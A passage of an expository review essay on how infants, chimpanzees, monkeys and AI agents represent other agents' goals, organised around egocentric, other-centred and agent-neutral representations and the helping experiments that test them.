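# Egocentric and allocentric representation of other agents' goals, and its role in cooperation

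## Goals, helping and points of view: the basic notions

People, animals and some machines pursue goals, and an agent that lives or works among others must deal with their goals as well as its own. It may treat another agent's goal as an obstacle or a convenience, assume that others want what it wants, or represent the goal as belonging to the other agent. Psychologists, animal-behaviour researchers and computer scientists study which of these an agent does, partly because the answer may explain why humans cooperate as much as they do, and partly because it may show engineers what a cooperative machine needs. The words *egocentric* (centred on oneself) and *allocentric* (not centred on oneself) come from research on how minds represent space, and few researchers have applied them to goals.

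A simple scene illustrates most of the problem. A person reaches for a stick but cannot get it, and an observer standing close to the stick could hand it over. The observer may notice the goal by seeing the outstretched arm as a reach for the stick. The observer may also represent the goal as the person's, regardless of what the observer wants. The observer may care whether the person gets the stick, and may know how to further the goal, which is trivial here but would not be if the stick were in a locked box.

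An agent can have some of these four without the others. A commuter who sees a stranger running for the bus but does not hold the door lacks only the caring. A toddler who brings toys to console a weeping adult cares, but does not know what would work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports both kinds of failure in a 2026 study of language-model agents that lost nothing by helping. Some understood the task but did not cooperate until they had a tiny incentive, while others struggled with the execution and did better with an explicit protocol.

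Noticing a goal is harder to separate from representing whose goal it is. In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, Kenward and Gredebäck (2013) showed 17-month-olds a ball-shaped agent that tried to get somewhere but could not get past a barrier. Infants lifted the ball over the barrier, and did so less often when the barrier could not have been what was stopping it. They may have sympathized with the ball, but Kenward and Gredebäck allow that they may instead have caught its goal by a kind of contagion. An infant who has caught a goal this way need not represent it as anyone else's.

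Standard accounts of helping tend not to separate a goal from the person who has it. Dunfield (2014), in *A construct divided*, lists three requirements: recognising that another person has a problem, working out its cause, and being motivated to do something about it. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, require that the helper know something about the goal and the obstacle, and be willing to make an effort. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, the source of the stick scene, shows how easily an experiment can leave out whose goal it is. The experimenters tested 36 chimpanzees with a wooden stick, and 36 infants aged 18 months in a similar situation, varying whether the recipient reached for the object and whether the recipient offered a reward for it. A subject who responds to the recipient's goal should hand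 the object over more often when the recipient reaches, and a subject who wants a reward should do so more often when one is offered. These comparisons are sensible, but an observer who thinks "she wants that stick" would produce the same results as one in whom the sight of reaching merely creates a wish for the stick to be over there.

Caring is also ambiguous, since someone can hand over a stick for the other person's sake or because that person's gratitude could be useful. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) raises this question about AI agents in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents appeared to give up some of their own chances of success to benefit a group, but the public evidence does not settle whether they valued the others' success for its own sake.

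### The vocabulary of helping

A *goal* is an outcome towards which an agent directs its behaviour, here having the stick in hand. The stick itself is the object of the goal. This distinction matters when the observer also wants the stick, because the two then have different goals with the same object, and at most one of those goals can be achieved. *Goal attribution* means representing an agent's behaviour as directed at a particular outcome, as when a child who sees the outstretched arm expects the hand to close on the stick and not on the cup beside it.

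*Instrumental helping*, or targeted helping, means acting so that another agent can reach a goal it is failing to reach, as when the observer hands over the stick. Dunfield distinguishes helping from sharing and comforting by the need that each addresses. *Sharing* responds to an unmet desire for a resource, and the giver gives up some of it, as when the observer gives the person a few nuts from a bag. *Comforting* responds to emotional distress, as when the observer puts an arm round someone who is crying. To respond well, the observer has to identify the need correctly, because food will help someone who is crying from hunger, but someone too upset to eat needs company first. In one experiment that Dunfield reviews, children aged two to four responded consistently to each kind of need, but their responses to the different kinds did not correlate, so a test of sharing is poor evidence about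 helping.

Some researchers define helping more broadly. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* treats it as any action that leaves the other agent better off on balance, such as clearing a short path to an object the agent would have reached anyway by a longer one.

*Altruism* is the most easily misunderstood of these terms because its meaning varies by field. Psychologists usually mean a motive, concern for another's welfare without regard to one's own gain. The standard example is an anonymous gift to a stranger. Behavioural economists mean an act that requires the actor to give something up. Biologists mean an act that benefits another and lowers the actor's chances of surviving and reproducing, whatever the motive. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic in the biological sense, whether or not it cares about anyone. Kopp, Kanngiesser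 and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, explain these differences and decline to use the word. Warneken (2013), in *What Do Children and Chimpanzees Reveal About Human Altruism?*, reserves it for the motive.

In *mutualism* both parties gain from the act itself, as when two people bail out a boat they are both sitting in. *Reciprocity* involves a delay. The observer hands over the stick today and is worse off for now, and the person returns the favour next week. The two can be hard to tell apart. On one theory of human evolution, which *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reviews critically, early humans had to forage together and so had a direct interest in helping anyone who might be a partner later. *Collaboration* means that two or more agents act together towards an outcome, each doing a part, as when two people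 carry a table through a door. Helping does not require collaboration, since the observer can hand over the stick without any interest in what happens to it afterwards.

### From places to goals

Someone at a table can describe a cup's location in two ways. "The cup is to my left" is egocentric because it places the cup relative to the speaker's body, and it may stop being true when the speaker walks round the table. "The cup is north of the plate" is allocentric because it relates the cup to other things, so it stays true wherever the speaker goes. Grasping the cup requires knowing where it is relative to one's hand, while drawing a map of the table requires knowing where the things on it are relative to each other. People constantly convert between the two. *Navigating space and the developing mind* describes how the senses deliver egocentric information, from which the brain typically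 builds an allocentric map, and how a person following a map has to turn it back into lefts and rights. The two kinds of description are different even if the brain has no truly allocentric code, which researchers still debate, as *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* explains.

Frith and de Vignemont (2005), in *Egocentrism, allocentrism, and Asperger syndrome*, extended the contrast from objects to people. In an egocentric stance, one represents others only in relation to oneself. In an allocentric stance, one represents their existence and mental states as independent of oneself. In an example they take from the psychologist Jean Piaget, a young child easily grasps that a woman is *my mother* but has more trouble grasping that she is also my father's wife. Their paper opens with a young man whose mother had a gastric upset and could only sip weak tea. He brought her a big bag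 of fish and chips to cheer her up. He had noticed that something was wrong and wanted to help, but he seems to have considered what would have cheered *him* up. Frith and de Vignemont offered the story as a portrait of Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that clinicians have since merged into autism spectrum disorder, but people without the diagnosis make this kind of mistake too.

Taking another person's viewpoint is still egocentric rather than allocentric in Frith and de Vignemont's sense. In Piaget's three-mountains task, a child looks at a model landscape and picks the picture that shows what a person on another side of it would see. They argue that a child who succeeds has only moved an egocentric viewpoint to a new place. "The stick is out of her reach" is also egocentric, because it locates the stick relative to her body.

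An observer represents the person's goal egocentrically if it registers her outstretched arm only as a threat to a stick it wants for itself, or if it wants the stick and so assumes that she does too. The representation is other-centred if the observer represents the stick as what *she* is after, whatever the observer itself wants. It is agent-neutral if the observer represents the stick's being over there as an outcome worth bringing about, without attributing that goal to anyone. *Allocentric* covers both other-centred and agent-neutral representations. The analogy with space is imperfect here, because "north of the plate" doesn't depend on anyone's viewpoint, whereas a goal normally belongs to somebody. A representation of a goal that isn't centred on the observer may therefore be centred on another agent or on nobody.

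Few researchers who run helping experiments apply "egocentric" or "allocentric" to goals, and sorting their results this way extends Frith and de Vignemont's usage. The words vary in meaning, too. Proulx, Todorov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Where am I?* that "egocentric" most often describes a personality, while "allocentric" generally describes a way of coding space. Research on artificial agents has also kept to the spatial sense. For example, *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) examined whether agents learn to take another's perspective more easily when their input gives positions relative to themselves or independently of themselves.

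### What counts as prosocial

Helping, sharing and comforting are all forms of *prosocial behaviour*, but researchers who seem to disagree about whether an animal is prosocial sometimes just define the term differently. Kopp and colleagues count behaviour as prosocial only if it directly benefits another individual, the actor intends this benefit, and the actor does it voluntarily, meaning that it could have acted otherwise. The actor need not sacrifice anything or have any particular motive, so a favour done in the hope of repayment can qualify.

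When Kopp and colleagues apply these criteria to published studies, much of the apparent helping becomes doubtful. Toddlers who join in household chores look helpful, but parents report that they unfold laundry as well as fold it, and load the dishwasher with clean dishes, so they may mainly want to do something with an adult. Brown capuchin monkeys passed tokens to a neighbour, but they kept passing them when there was no neighbour, as long as they could see the apparatus. In another study, capuchins retrieved an object more often when a human reached for it, but the reaching hand may have drawn their attention to the object, an effect psychologists call stimulus enhancement. The stick scene is open to a similar doubt, because keepers often reward captive primates for fetching things and stretch out a hand as they ask.

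Kopp and colleagues accept other results but classify them differently. Some experimenters give an animal a choice between food for itself alone and food for itself and a partner, and call the generous choice sharing. Kopp and colleagues object that the animal never possesses the partner's portion and so has nothing to give up. When bonobos opened a door to let another bonobo in to some food, the experimenters called it sharing, but Kopp and colleagues call it helping.

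Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025), in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes*, keep the intention and drop the benefit. They cross the two in a table, which comes out like this for the stick:

| | Observer means her to get the stick | Observer does not |
|---|---|---|
| She gets it | Observer hands it over | Observer kicks it within reach by accident |
| She does not | Observer throws it and it falls short | Observer walks past |

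Everyone in this dispute agrees that handing over the stick is prosocial and that the lucky kick is not. They disagree about the throw that falls short, which Li and colleagues count as prosocial and Kopp and colleagues do not.

Li and colleagues argue that "benefit" is hard to define. A parent who buckles a protesting child into a car seat benefits the child in the parent's view but not in the child's. In many helping experiments the adult drops the object on purpose, so the infant who returns it meets no real need. They add that their definition is no less strict than that of Kopp and colleagues, who already have to judge intentions to rule out accidents and can use the same judgement to tell a failed attempt from no attempt. Failed attempts are also informative about toddlers whose skills lag behind their intentions, and about observers, since infants prefer an unsuccessful helper to a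 successful hinderer.

For a question about how agents represent goals, Li and colleagues have the better case, because an observer who throws short may have represented the goal just as well as one who throws straight. Kopp and colleagues worry that a researcher can see a success but must guess at the aim of a failure. But researchers must also infer the intention behind a success, and the checks Kopp and colleagues recommend, such as whether the animal acts only when a partner is present and in need, work for failures too. It therefore makes sense to call behaviour prosocial if the actor intends it to benefit another, even if it fails or the actor gives up nothing.

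### The argument

Pieces of the following argument turn up across the literature on children, apes and machines, though seldom all together.

1. To help another agent instrumentally, one must have an other-centred representation of its goal.
2. Humans help one another instrumentally.
3. Chimpanzees, which are among humans' closest living relatives, do not.
4. Therefore other-centred goal representation is a precondition of human-like cooperation.
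5. Therefore machines need it too, if they are to cooperate as humans do.

Warneken holds that a child who helps competently must be able to represent the other person's unfulfilled goal, which is close to premise 1. The premise has to be a claim about minds, so its truth should not follow from the definition of helping. Kopp and colleagues define helping as assistance that rests on an appraisal of the other's situation or needs, which makes part of premise 1 true by definition. If helping means only acting so that another can reach its goal, the premise could turn out false.

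Whether chimpanzees help others is more disputed than whether humans do. Warneken and Tomasello found that 22 of 24 infants aged 18 months helped an adult they had just met in at least one task. One possible explanation for chimpanzees' apparent reluctance to help, according to Scientific American's *Chimpanzees Help, But Only When Asked*, is that they cannot understand another individual's goals. Hepach and Tomasello (2025), in *Instrumental helping motivations of children and chimpanzees*, hold that chimpanzees reliably help in many circumstances but have different motives from children.

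*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) claims that the only way to develop a truly cooperative AI agent is to design one that can understand what other agents want and need. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) argues more cautiously from the human case. Cooperation requires anticipating what others will do, which depends on their beliefs and goals, and the strategies humans use to handle this may be critical for AI as well. *CooperBench* (2026) also lists understanding others' goals among the abilities that human cooperation relies on, and suggests that AI agents need the same coordination abilities to work with people as to work with one another.

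## Self-centred, other-centred and agent-neutral representations of a goal

The first premise of that argument requires a helper to have an other-centred representation of a goal. Testing the premise means distinguishing this representation from similar ones, which is easier if we separate the outcome from the agent whose goal it is.

### Four ways to represent a reach

G(o, x) denotes a representation of outcome o as the goal of agent x. In the stick scene, x may be *her*, the person reaching, or *self*, the observer. G(o, –) means that the observer represents the outcome as worth bringing about but does not represent whose goal it is.

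An *effect-only* representation contains the observer's own goal, G(o, self), and a judgement about whether the other agent's behaviour makes o more or less likely. Her reach may make o less likely, or it may help, as when she leans out of the way of a cup the observer wants.

A *projected* representation names her as the goal's owner but copies the outcome from the observer's own goal. An observer who wants the stick arrives at G(stick in her hand, her), which may well be true and is written the same way as a correct attribution. But if the observer's wants change, the goal it attributes to her changes too, even though she keeps reaching as before. The young man who brought fish and chips to his sick mother seems to have projected his own goal.

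An *other-centred* representation has the same form, G(stick in her hand, her), but depends on her behaviour and circumstances, not on what the observer wants. An *agent-neutral* representation, G(o, –), specifies no agent. Of the four representations, the effect-only and projected ones are egocentric.

An outcome can include a person who does not have the goal of bringing it about. A nurse may regard "the patient in bed four takes her tablets" as worth bringing about even when the patient is strongly against taking them. The patient is then part of the outcome, o, but she is not x, the agent who has the goal. This matters for the agent-neutral case because an observer could represent "the stick is in her hand" as a good outcome, and so seem to have her in mind, without representing her as wanting anything.

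Small changes to the stick scene would tell each pair apart:

| Pair | Change to the scene | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Effect-only, projected | The observer wants the stick. She has not moved, and a fence keeps her from interfering. | Only the projecting observer expects her to try for the stick. |
| Effect-only, other-centred | The observer has no use for the stick, and her reaching costs it nothing. | Only the other-centred observer expects her to go round an obstacle to get the stick. |
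| Effect-only, agent-neutral | The observer has nothing to gain from moving the stick. | Only the agent-neutral observer pushes it over. |
| Projected, other-centred | The observer wants the cup. She has only ever reached for the stick. | The projecting observer offers her the cup, and the other-centred observer offers the stick. |
| Projected, agent-neutral | She gives up and leaves the room. | Only the agent-neutral observer still moves the stick to where she was. |
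| Other-centred, agent-neutral | A man arrives who wants the stick to stay where it is. | Only the other-centred observer expects the two people to get in each other's way. |

Some of these tests measure what the observer expects, and others measure what it does. An observer's failure to help cannot show that it lacks the representation, because it may not care about the other agent.

The last row shows why the word "allocentric" is not specific enough. Suppose she wants the stick moved and he wants it left alone. An other-centred observer can hold both G(stick moves, her) and G(stick stays, him) without contradiction, much as a spectator knows that each of two chess players wants to win. Without the owners, these become G(stick moves, –) and G(stick stays, –), and no action can satisfy both. The agent-neutral observer has to drop one goal or switch between them, and it cannot foresee a quarrel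 because it does not represent who wants what. Leaving out the owner causes no problem when there is only one recipient, as in the original stick experiment, or when everyone's goals are compatible.

### The tiger in the street

Nanay (2020), in *Vicarious representation*, similarly sorts the properties of objects into three kinds. Fully specifying a *self-centred* property requires mentioning the subject who represents it, an *other-centred* property requires mentioning some other particular agent, and an uncentred property requires neither. For example, if the observer's friend Jane cannot eat gluten, a loaf may be edible, and edible for the observer, but not edible for Jane. Self-centred properties guide every bodily action, such as grasping a cup, but the person acting does not have to think about themselves. Nanay calls attributing other-centred properties to an object *vicarious representation*,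 and holds that it is much simpler than attributing mental states to anyone.

In the main example, someone sitting behind a heavily reinforced window sees a tiger approaching a neighbour from behind as she stands in the street, deep in thought. The onlooker is safe and doesn't need to run away from the tiger, but the neighbour does. She has no thoughts about the tiger because she doesn't know it is there, which may make the onlooker more alarmed. The danger could also be a very quiet train, but the neighbour must be an agent, because a cardboard box could not do anything about the danger.

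A defender of mindreading could reply that the onlooker does attribute a mental state, ignorance of the tiger, and compares it with what the onlooker knows. Nanay finds this explanation too elaborate for so basic a reaction. The reaction's speed alone doesn't rule the explanation out, because people do many elaborate things quickly. But the example only needs to show that one *can* see a danger to someone without considering what she knows, and a parent who snatches a toddler back from the kerb seems to do this.

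It is less clear that the example contains a goal, because the neighbour is not trying to escape from the tiger. "Something she should run away from" describes the danger the tiger poses to her, so the onlooker has represented an effect on her. This resembles an effect-only representation, with the neighbour in place of the self. It is not G(o, her), but it is enough for some prosocial behaviour, such as shouting a warning.

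The properties that Nanay calls action-relevant, such as being graspable for Jane, also differ from goals, because they concern what Jane could do rather than what she is trying to do. If a stick and a cup are both within her reach, both are graspable for her, but she may be trying to get only one of them.

The difference shows in one of the experiments that Nanay reinterprets, in which 12-month-olds watched a triangle help a circle up a slope and a square get in its way, and preferred the triangle. On Nanay's reading, infants see the triangle as offering the circle an action with a positive value, and the square as offering one with a negative value. But a push uphill is good for the circle only if the circle is trying to go uphill, which is a goal, or at least if being at the top is better for it, which is another effect. It is not obvious which of these applies on Nanay's account.

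An observer might attribute a goal without attributing a mental state. *motor representation in goal ascription* distinguishes functional from representational goal ascription, and suggests that the functional kind may develop earlier, while the representational kind may be necessary for understanding others as planners with several things to get done. The tiger example is therefore compatible with an other-centred goal that involves no theory of mind, but it isn't an example of one.

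Nanay also discusses a result that bears on the agent-neutral case. Kampis and colleagues (2013) repeatedly showed 10-month-olds one agent choosing a yellow cube over a green pyramid, and the infants then expected a different agent to choose the cube too. The design ruled out the possibility that the infants liked the cube themselves and projected this preference onto the new agent. Kampis and colleagues concluded that infants attach the preference to the cube and not to the agent, which is written here as G(get the cube, –). Nanay replies that infants may first see the cube as offering something to agent A and then as offering the same thing to agent B, representing both agents in so little detail that swapping them makes no difference.

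The infants' expectations did not change when one agent replaced another, so on this evidence the simpler description of their goal representation is the agent-neutral one. The evidence is weak, however, because adults also generalise from one person to another. Someone who has seen a guest choose chocolate cake over fruit may expect the next guest to do the same, while still knowing whose preference was whose. A better test would have the second agent choose the pyramid several times, and then see whether infants could track the two preferences separately.

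### Two halves of a goal

*Intentional relations and social understanding* (Barresi and Moore, 1996) offers a possible explanation of how the representation of a goal comes to include a place for the goal's owner. It defines an *intentional relation* as any activity directed at a real or imagined object. This has three components: an agent, an object, and a relation between them, such as seeing, wanting or fearing. Barresi and Moore proposed that an organism's information about its own activity differs in kind from its information about the activity of others, and that each kind shows only part of the intentional relation.

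*The Role of Second-Person Information in the Development of Social Understanding* (Moore and Barresi, 2017) illustrates the difference. Someone reaching for a cookie is aware of the cookie, and perhaps of wanting it, but not of being the one who wants it. This *first-person information* includes the object but leaves out the agent, so it has the form G(cookie, –). Someone who watches another person turn and gaze into the distance is aware of the person and the turning, but not of what the person is looking at. This *third-person information* includes the agent but may leave out the object, and in this example it has the form G(?, her).

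If this is right, agents ordinarily experience their own goals in agent-neutral form. This also makes it easier to see how an infant could acquire a goal by contagion, as Kenward and Gredebäck suggested, since the acquired goal would have the same form as the infant's own goals.

To form G(o, her), an organism has to combine first-person and third-person information. Barresi and Moore called the mechanism that does this the *intentional schema*. It works best when two agents are doing the same thing to the same object at the same time. An infant who follows an adult's gaze to a toy has third-person information about the adult looking and first-person information about the toy. By combining them, the infant can form a representation of *looking at a toy* that applies to either person. Imitation also provides opportunities to combine the two kinds of information.

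Barresi and Moore's four levels of social understanding differ in how far an organism integrates the two sources and how much its imagination contributes. They placed most animals at the lowest level, where there is no integration. An animal at this level can respond skilfully to what others do without representing their activity and its own in the same terms. At the two intermediate levels, organisms represent intentional relations in a way that applies equally to self and other. Great apes are the only nonhuman species they placed at these levels. Only humans reach the highest level, where an individual can represent relations to mental objects. Children pass through the upper three levels as their imagination develops.

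This placement is hard to reconcile with the view that chimpanzees fail to help because they cannot represent another's goal. If apes are at an intermediate level, they could represent a goal in a format that applies to others as well as themselves, and any failure to help would need another explanation. However, there was little experimental evidence at the time for placing apes at any level. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, the experiments on goals available by 1997 included some success by a single language-trained chimpanzee and a study in which chimpanzees basically failed to distinguish intentional from accidental actions.

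Prince (1996) objected that the theory treats the development of a child and the evolution of a species as equivalent. That would be reasonable if evolution only added new stages at the end of an ancestor's development, but it can also start a new pathway partway through. A human one-year-old may therefore already be on a pathway that no ape takes, in which case an ape's level on a scale built from children would be little evidence of how the ape represents goals.

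Other critics objected that the infant in this theory is a spectator who observes self and other and compares them. In their 2017 paper, Moore and Barresi accept part of the criticism and add five kinds of *second-person information*, which arises only when two agents interact. In the first four, the other's behaviour is directed at oneself, follows one's own at predictable moments, is a relevant response to what one did, or carries feeling that keeps both parties engaged. The fifth is the alignment of both parties on a common object. Infants are sensitive to some of this information very early. They become distressed when a live video of their mother is replaced by a recording, in which she behaves much as before but no longer in time with them. Her behaviour in the recording is also no longer a relevant response to theirs, so, as Moore and Barresi note, it is unclear which change upsets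 them.

The first four kinds keep an interaction going but need not involve any object outside it. Only the fifth presents an infant with both halves of an intentional relation at the same time, and infants get little of it until near the end of their first year. Younger infants play with either a person or a toy, while older infants push the toy towards their mother and then look at her face.

Even then, on this account, infants do not yet represent themselves and the adult as two independent agents, although they notice whether their own activity and the adult's are aligned on the toy. Moore and Barresi suggest that infants may learn the distinction from misalignment, as when the infant wants the toy and the adult is busy with something else. In support, they point out that children learn new actions from a partner by the end of their first year, but learn them readily from watching others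 only towards the middle of their second. The later ability is associated with recognising oneself, another sign that a child understands persons as individuals. This fits the theory but does not show that experience of misalignment causes the change.

The stick scene is an easy case by these standards. An observer watching someone gaze into the distance cannot see the object of the gaze, but an observer watching an arm stretch towards a stick has the stick almost in view. Moore and Barresi allow that the gap between self and other is small for manual actions on nearby objects, so success with sticks and cups does not imply success with distant or abstract goals.

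### Goals as good things to bring about

Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, start with two ways to explain why someone, Max, is taking an umbrella. One explanation is that he wants to stay dry and believes an umbrella will keep him dry. The other is that getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella is a good way to prevent it. The first refers to Max's mental states, and the second to facts about rain and umbrellas that count in favour of taking one. They think toddlers understand actions in the second way. They call this *teleology*, in a sense close to Aristotle's, where a goal explains an action because it is something good to achieve.

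Reasons of this kind are objective. In *The practical other*, Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) give the example of a hungry person who goes to the cafeteria. If the cafeteria is closed, that person was wrong to think there was a good reason to go. The reasons are also public. If a hungry person can't walk because of a recent knee operation, their hunger gives other people a reason to fetch them some food. At this basic level, a reason is tied to a particular agent mostly because that agent is able to act on it.

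On Roessler and Perner's account, a toddler who sees why an adult is reaching for a pen already sees something good about the adult's having it, and so has a reason to hand it over if the adult can't get it. They think understanding a goal and wanting to further it develop together, whereas many psychologists treat these as separate achievements. On their view, goal adoption, or coming to want an outcome because another agent is pursuing it, needs no special explanation. They add that a child who understands the goal may still not help, because the child is distracted or has better reasons to do something else.

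In the notation above, the toddler has G(adult has the pen, –). The adult is in the outcome, as the person who needs the pen, but the owner's place is empty because the child does not represent the pen as good *from the adult's point of view*. Roessler and Perner distinguish "good for Max" from "good, according to Max". If Millie is a frog, getting wet can be pleasant for Millie and unpleasant for Max without the two disagreeing about anything. A child can grasp this without any notion of differing points of view. Roessler and Perner insist that the child has a reason to help *her* get on with what she is doing, beyond any reason to want the pen moved, so they would deny that the adult is incidental.

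Roessler and Perner object to a rival view, on which infants take a goal to be the function of a bodily movement, as pumping blood is the function of the heart, so that the goal belongs to nobody. They argue that one can help a heart to do its job by fitting a pacemaker, but that helping the heart isn't helping *someone*. The objection works if toddlers' helping is directed at a person from the start. It has less force in the case of an infant who lifts a ball-shaped agent over a barrier, since that infant might only be helping a movement to reach its end point.

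Pure teleology gives wrong predictions when people are mistaken. In the standard false-belief test, Max puts some chocolate away and does not see someone move it. Asked where Max will look, most children under about four name the place where the chocolate is, which is where Max has good reason to go. Older children name the place where he left it. Perner and colleagues argue that the older children still use teleology but have learned to apply it within another person's perspective. On this account, the children reason that if the chocolate were still in the old place, Max would have good reason to look there.

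On this account, false-belief reasoning is a form of counterfactual reasoning, so children should make the same mistakes in both. In one story, a mother puts sweets on a high shelf. Her tall son takes them to his room, but her small daughter could not have reached them. When asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead, most seven- and eight-year-olds wrongly say the girl's room. In a matched version, the mother mistakes the boy for the girl, and children tend to make the same error when asked where she thinks the sweets are. Perner and colleagues note that a child who simply imagined being the mother should have answered correctly.

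The teleological account predicts that children come to understand incompatible goals at about the same age as false beliefs. If a goal is something objectively good to bring about, then "my tower gets finished" and "my tower gets taken apart" cannot both be goals, and a child needs the idea of a perspective to make sense of two players who pursue them. Many developmental psychologists have held that children understand desires well before beliefs, but on this account that is true only when the desires are compatible.

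Perner and colleagues describe a test of this in which three children took turns to throw dice and collect beads, and the first to fill a stack won. The experimenters told the children that they could take beads either from a common supply or from another player. Children who passed a false-belief test took beads from other players two and a half times as often as children who failed it.

Teleology predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with the view that desires are easy to understand at any age. The result is still a correlation, however. Poaching takes some planning and a willingness to annoy a playmate, and children who are ahead in one respect are often ahead in others. The children who failed the false-belief test also poached sometimes, so they were not entirely unaware of the move. *Competition in Early Childhood*, a systematic review, concludes that the same nominally competitive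 situation can mean different things depending on the child, the relationship and the activity, which is a reason not to rely on a single game.

### Broccoli and crackers

The best-known evidence that toddlers can separate another person's desires from their own comes from *Early reasoning about desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997). An experimenter tasted broccoli and crackers in front of 14- and 18-month-olds, showing delight at one and disgust at the other, then held out a hand and asked for some. Most infants preferred the crackers. When the experimenter had liked the broccoli, the 14-month-olds gave the food they themselves preferred, which Repacholi and Gopnik described as responding egocentrically. The 18-month-olds gave the food the experimenter had enjoyed, even when they did not like it.

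This experiment matches the fourth row of the table almost exactly, with broccoli in place of the stick and crackers in place of the cup. The younger infants' choices fit projection, but they would look the same if an infant grabbed the more attractive food and then noticed the outstretched hand. The older infants' choices rule out projection, if the result holds. The age at which children can do this is less certain than the logic of the design. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* cites the same experiment for an ability that typically emerges from around two years.

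The 18-month-olds' responses are compatible with the teleological account because the two desires do not conflict. The experimenter can eat the broccoli while the child eats the crackers, and both outcomes can be good at once, as in the case of Max and the frog. If the desires did conflict, the responses would count against the account, since the children would seem to understand conflicting desires more than two years before they pass a false-belief test. Roessler and Perner cite this experiment as evidence that 18-month-olds could understand that what is good for someone depends on who it is. The child may hold G(she eats broccoli, her), or may hold G(she eats broccoli, –), having learned that broccoli agrees with her. Handing over the broccoli is the right response in either case.

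Children's success on the broccoli test at 18 months is consistent with their difficulty with poaching in the bead game until about four, because the two tasks test different distinctions. The broccoli test distinguishes projected from allocentric representations, while the bead game is meant to distinguish agent-neutral from other-centred ones. To test the second distinction with food, an experimenter could have one adult want the last piece of broccoli eaten and another want it saved, then ask the child what each will do.

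A further experiment that Perner and colleagues discuss shows that other demands can easily hide what a child knows about someone's needs. Children aged three to five saw an apple and a strange inedible object, and a puppet asked for the "heku", a made-up word. Children usually take a new word to name the thing they have no name for, so they handed over the strange object. When they had heard beforehand that the puppet was very hungry, most five-year-olds gave it the apple, but the younger children still gave it the strange object. The younger children presumably knew that a hungry puppet wants food, and Perner and colleagues attribute their failure to trouble understanding that one thing can have two names.

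### Whose reward a neuron registers

Behaviour leaves some of these distinctions open, but recordings from the brain offer another way to look for signs that a representation of a goal specifies whose goal it is. Chang, Gariépy and Platt (2013), in *Neuronal reference frames for social decisions in primate frontal cortex*, recorded from single neurons in macaques as they allocated rewards to themselves, to another monkey or to nobody. As the title suggests, they borrowed the idea of a reference frame from research on space.

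Neurons in three regions at the front of the monkey brain responded differently to rewards, depending on who received them. Those in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, responded mainly to rewards the monkey itself received. In the anterior cingulate sulcus, a groove on the inner surface of each hemisphere, neurons signalled rewards that went to the other monkey or to nobody. In the neighbouring anterior cingulate gyrus, some neurons responded to the other monkey's rewards, some to the monkey's own, and some to both.

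Neurons in the sulcus became active both when the other monkey got the reward and when neither monkey did. They therefore signalled that the recorded monkey had not been rewarded, which is egocentric, although their response to the other monkey's reward would look other-centred on its own. Only the gyrus contained neurons that responded specifically to the other monkey's reward. Other neurons there responded to either monkey's reward. These are closer to an agent-neutral code, since their activity indicates that a monkey was rewarded but not which one.

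*Social learning through prediction error in the brain* uses the term "other-referenced processing" for processing information about others, and describes theory of mind as relying heavily on it. The same review reports that monkeys fail false-belief tasks that infants pass. Evidently, a monkey's brain can keep another's rewards separate from its own without supporting everything humans do with that distinction.

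Receiving a reward is also different from having a goal. The second monkey in these experiments received what the first one gave it and did not have to pursue anything, so a neuron that responded to its reward represented something that happened to that monkey. To find a neuron that represents another's goal, researchers would have to record while the other monkey is still trying to get something, preferably something that the recorded monkey does not want.

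## How young children come to help, and how another's goal becomes theirs

In experiments on helping, unlike those on monkeys' rewards, someone is still trying to get something when the measurements begin. Warneken and Tomasello had a man fail at ten everyday tasks in front of 24 infants aged 18 months. The tasks were of four kinds, and each had a control version in which the man did something similar but had no problem. One example of each kind:

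| Problem | The man needs help | Control version | Who helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | He drops a marker and strains to reach it | He throws the marker down on purpose | Infants and chimpanzees |
| Obstacle | He wants to put magazines in a cabinet and bumps into its closed doors | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines on top | Infants |
| Wrong result | A book slips off the stack he is adding it to | He puts the book beside the stack | Infants |
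| Wrong means | A spoon falls into a box, and he gropes for it through a small hole, unaware of a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose | Infants |

Each infant saw five tasks with a problem and five controls. When the man had a problem, he looked only at the object for the first ten seconds, then looked back and forth between the object and the infant, and in the last ten seconds also mentioned the problem ("My marker!"). He never rewarded or praised the infants. In six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each kind, the infants did the helpful thing significantly more often than in the control version. They took about five seconds on average to help, and 84 per cent of their helpful acts came before the man had looked at them or said anything, so most were not responses to a request.

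The controls show that infants were not just putting things back or playing with cabinet doors. As in the stick experiment, they do not show whose goal the infants represented. They also do not show whether infants noticed that the man needed help. Paulus (2019) points out in *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* that a man who throws a marker away has no interest in it, so infants may have responded to his interest in the marker rather than his need for help.

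Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three human-raised chimpanzees, aged three to four and a half. A caretaker they knew well played the person who needed help. In the reaching tasks, each chimpanzee had up to 13 chances to fetch an object the caretaker needed and 13 to fetch one she did not. Alex fetched 5 needed objects, Annet 9 and Alexandra 10. Alexandra also fetched 3 objects the caretaker did not need, while the other two fetched none. The chimpanzees were slower than the infants and more often held on to the object for some seconds before giving it up. None helped reliably with the other three kinds of problem, even when the experimenters added two tasks that made the problem more obvious and allowed more time.

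Warneken and Tomasello suggest that both children and chimpanzees were willing to help, but that the chimpanzees had more trouble seeing what was needed. An arm stretched towards an object shows both what the person wants and how to help, whereas a man bumping into a cabinet does not. The researchers allow that children may also be more inclined to help. Three chimpanzees are too few to settle this, especially since people had previously rewarded them for handing over things they were already holding, though not for fetching things. A larger comparison a year later, *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, found that chimpanzees helped a stranger as much as infants did.

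### Seeing the goal but giving the wrong toy

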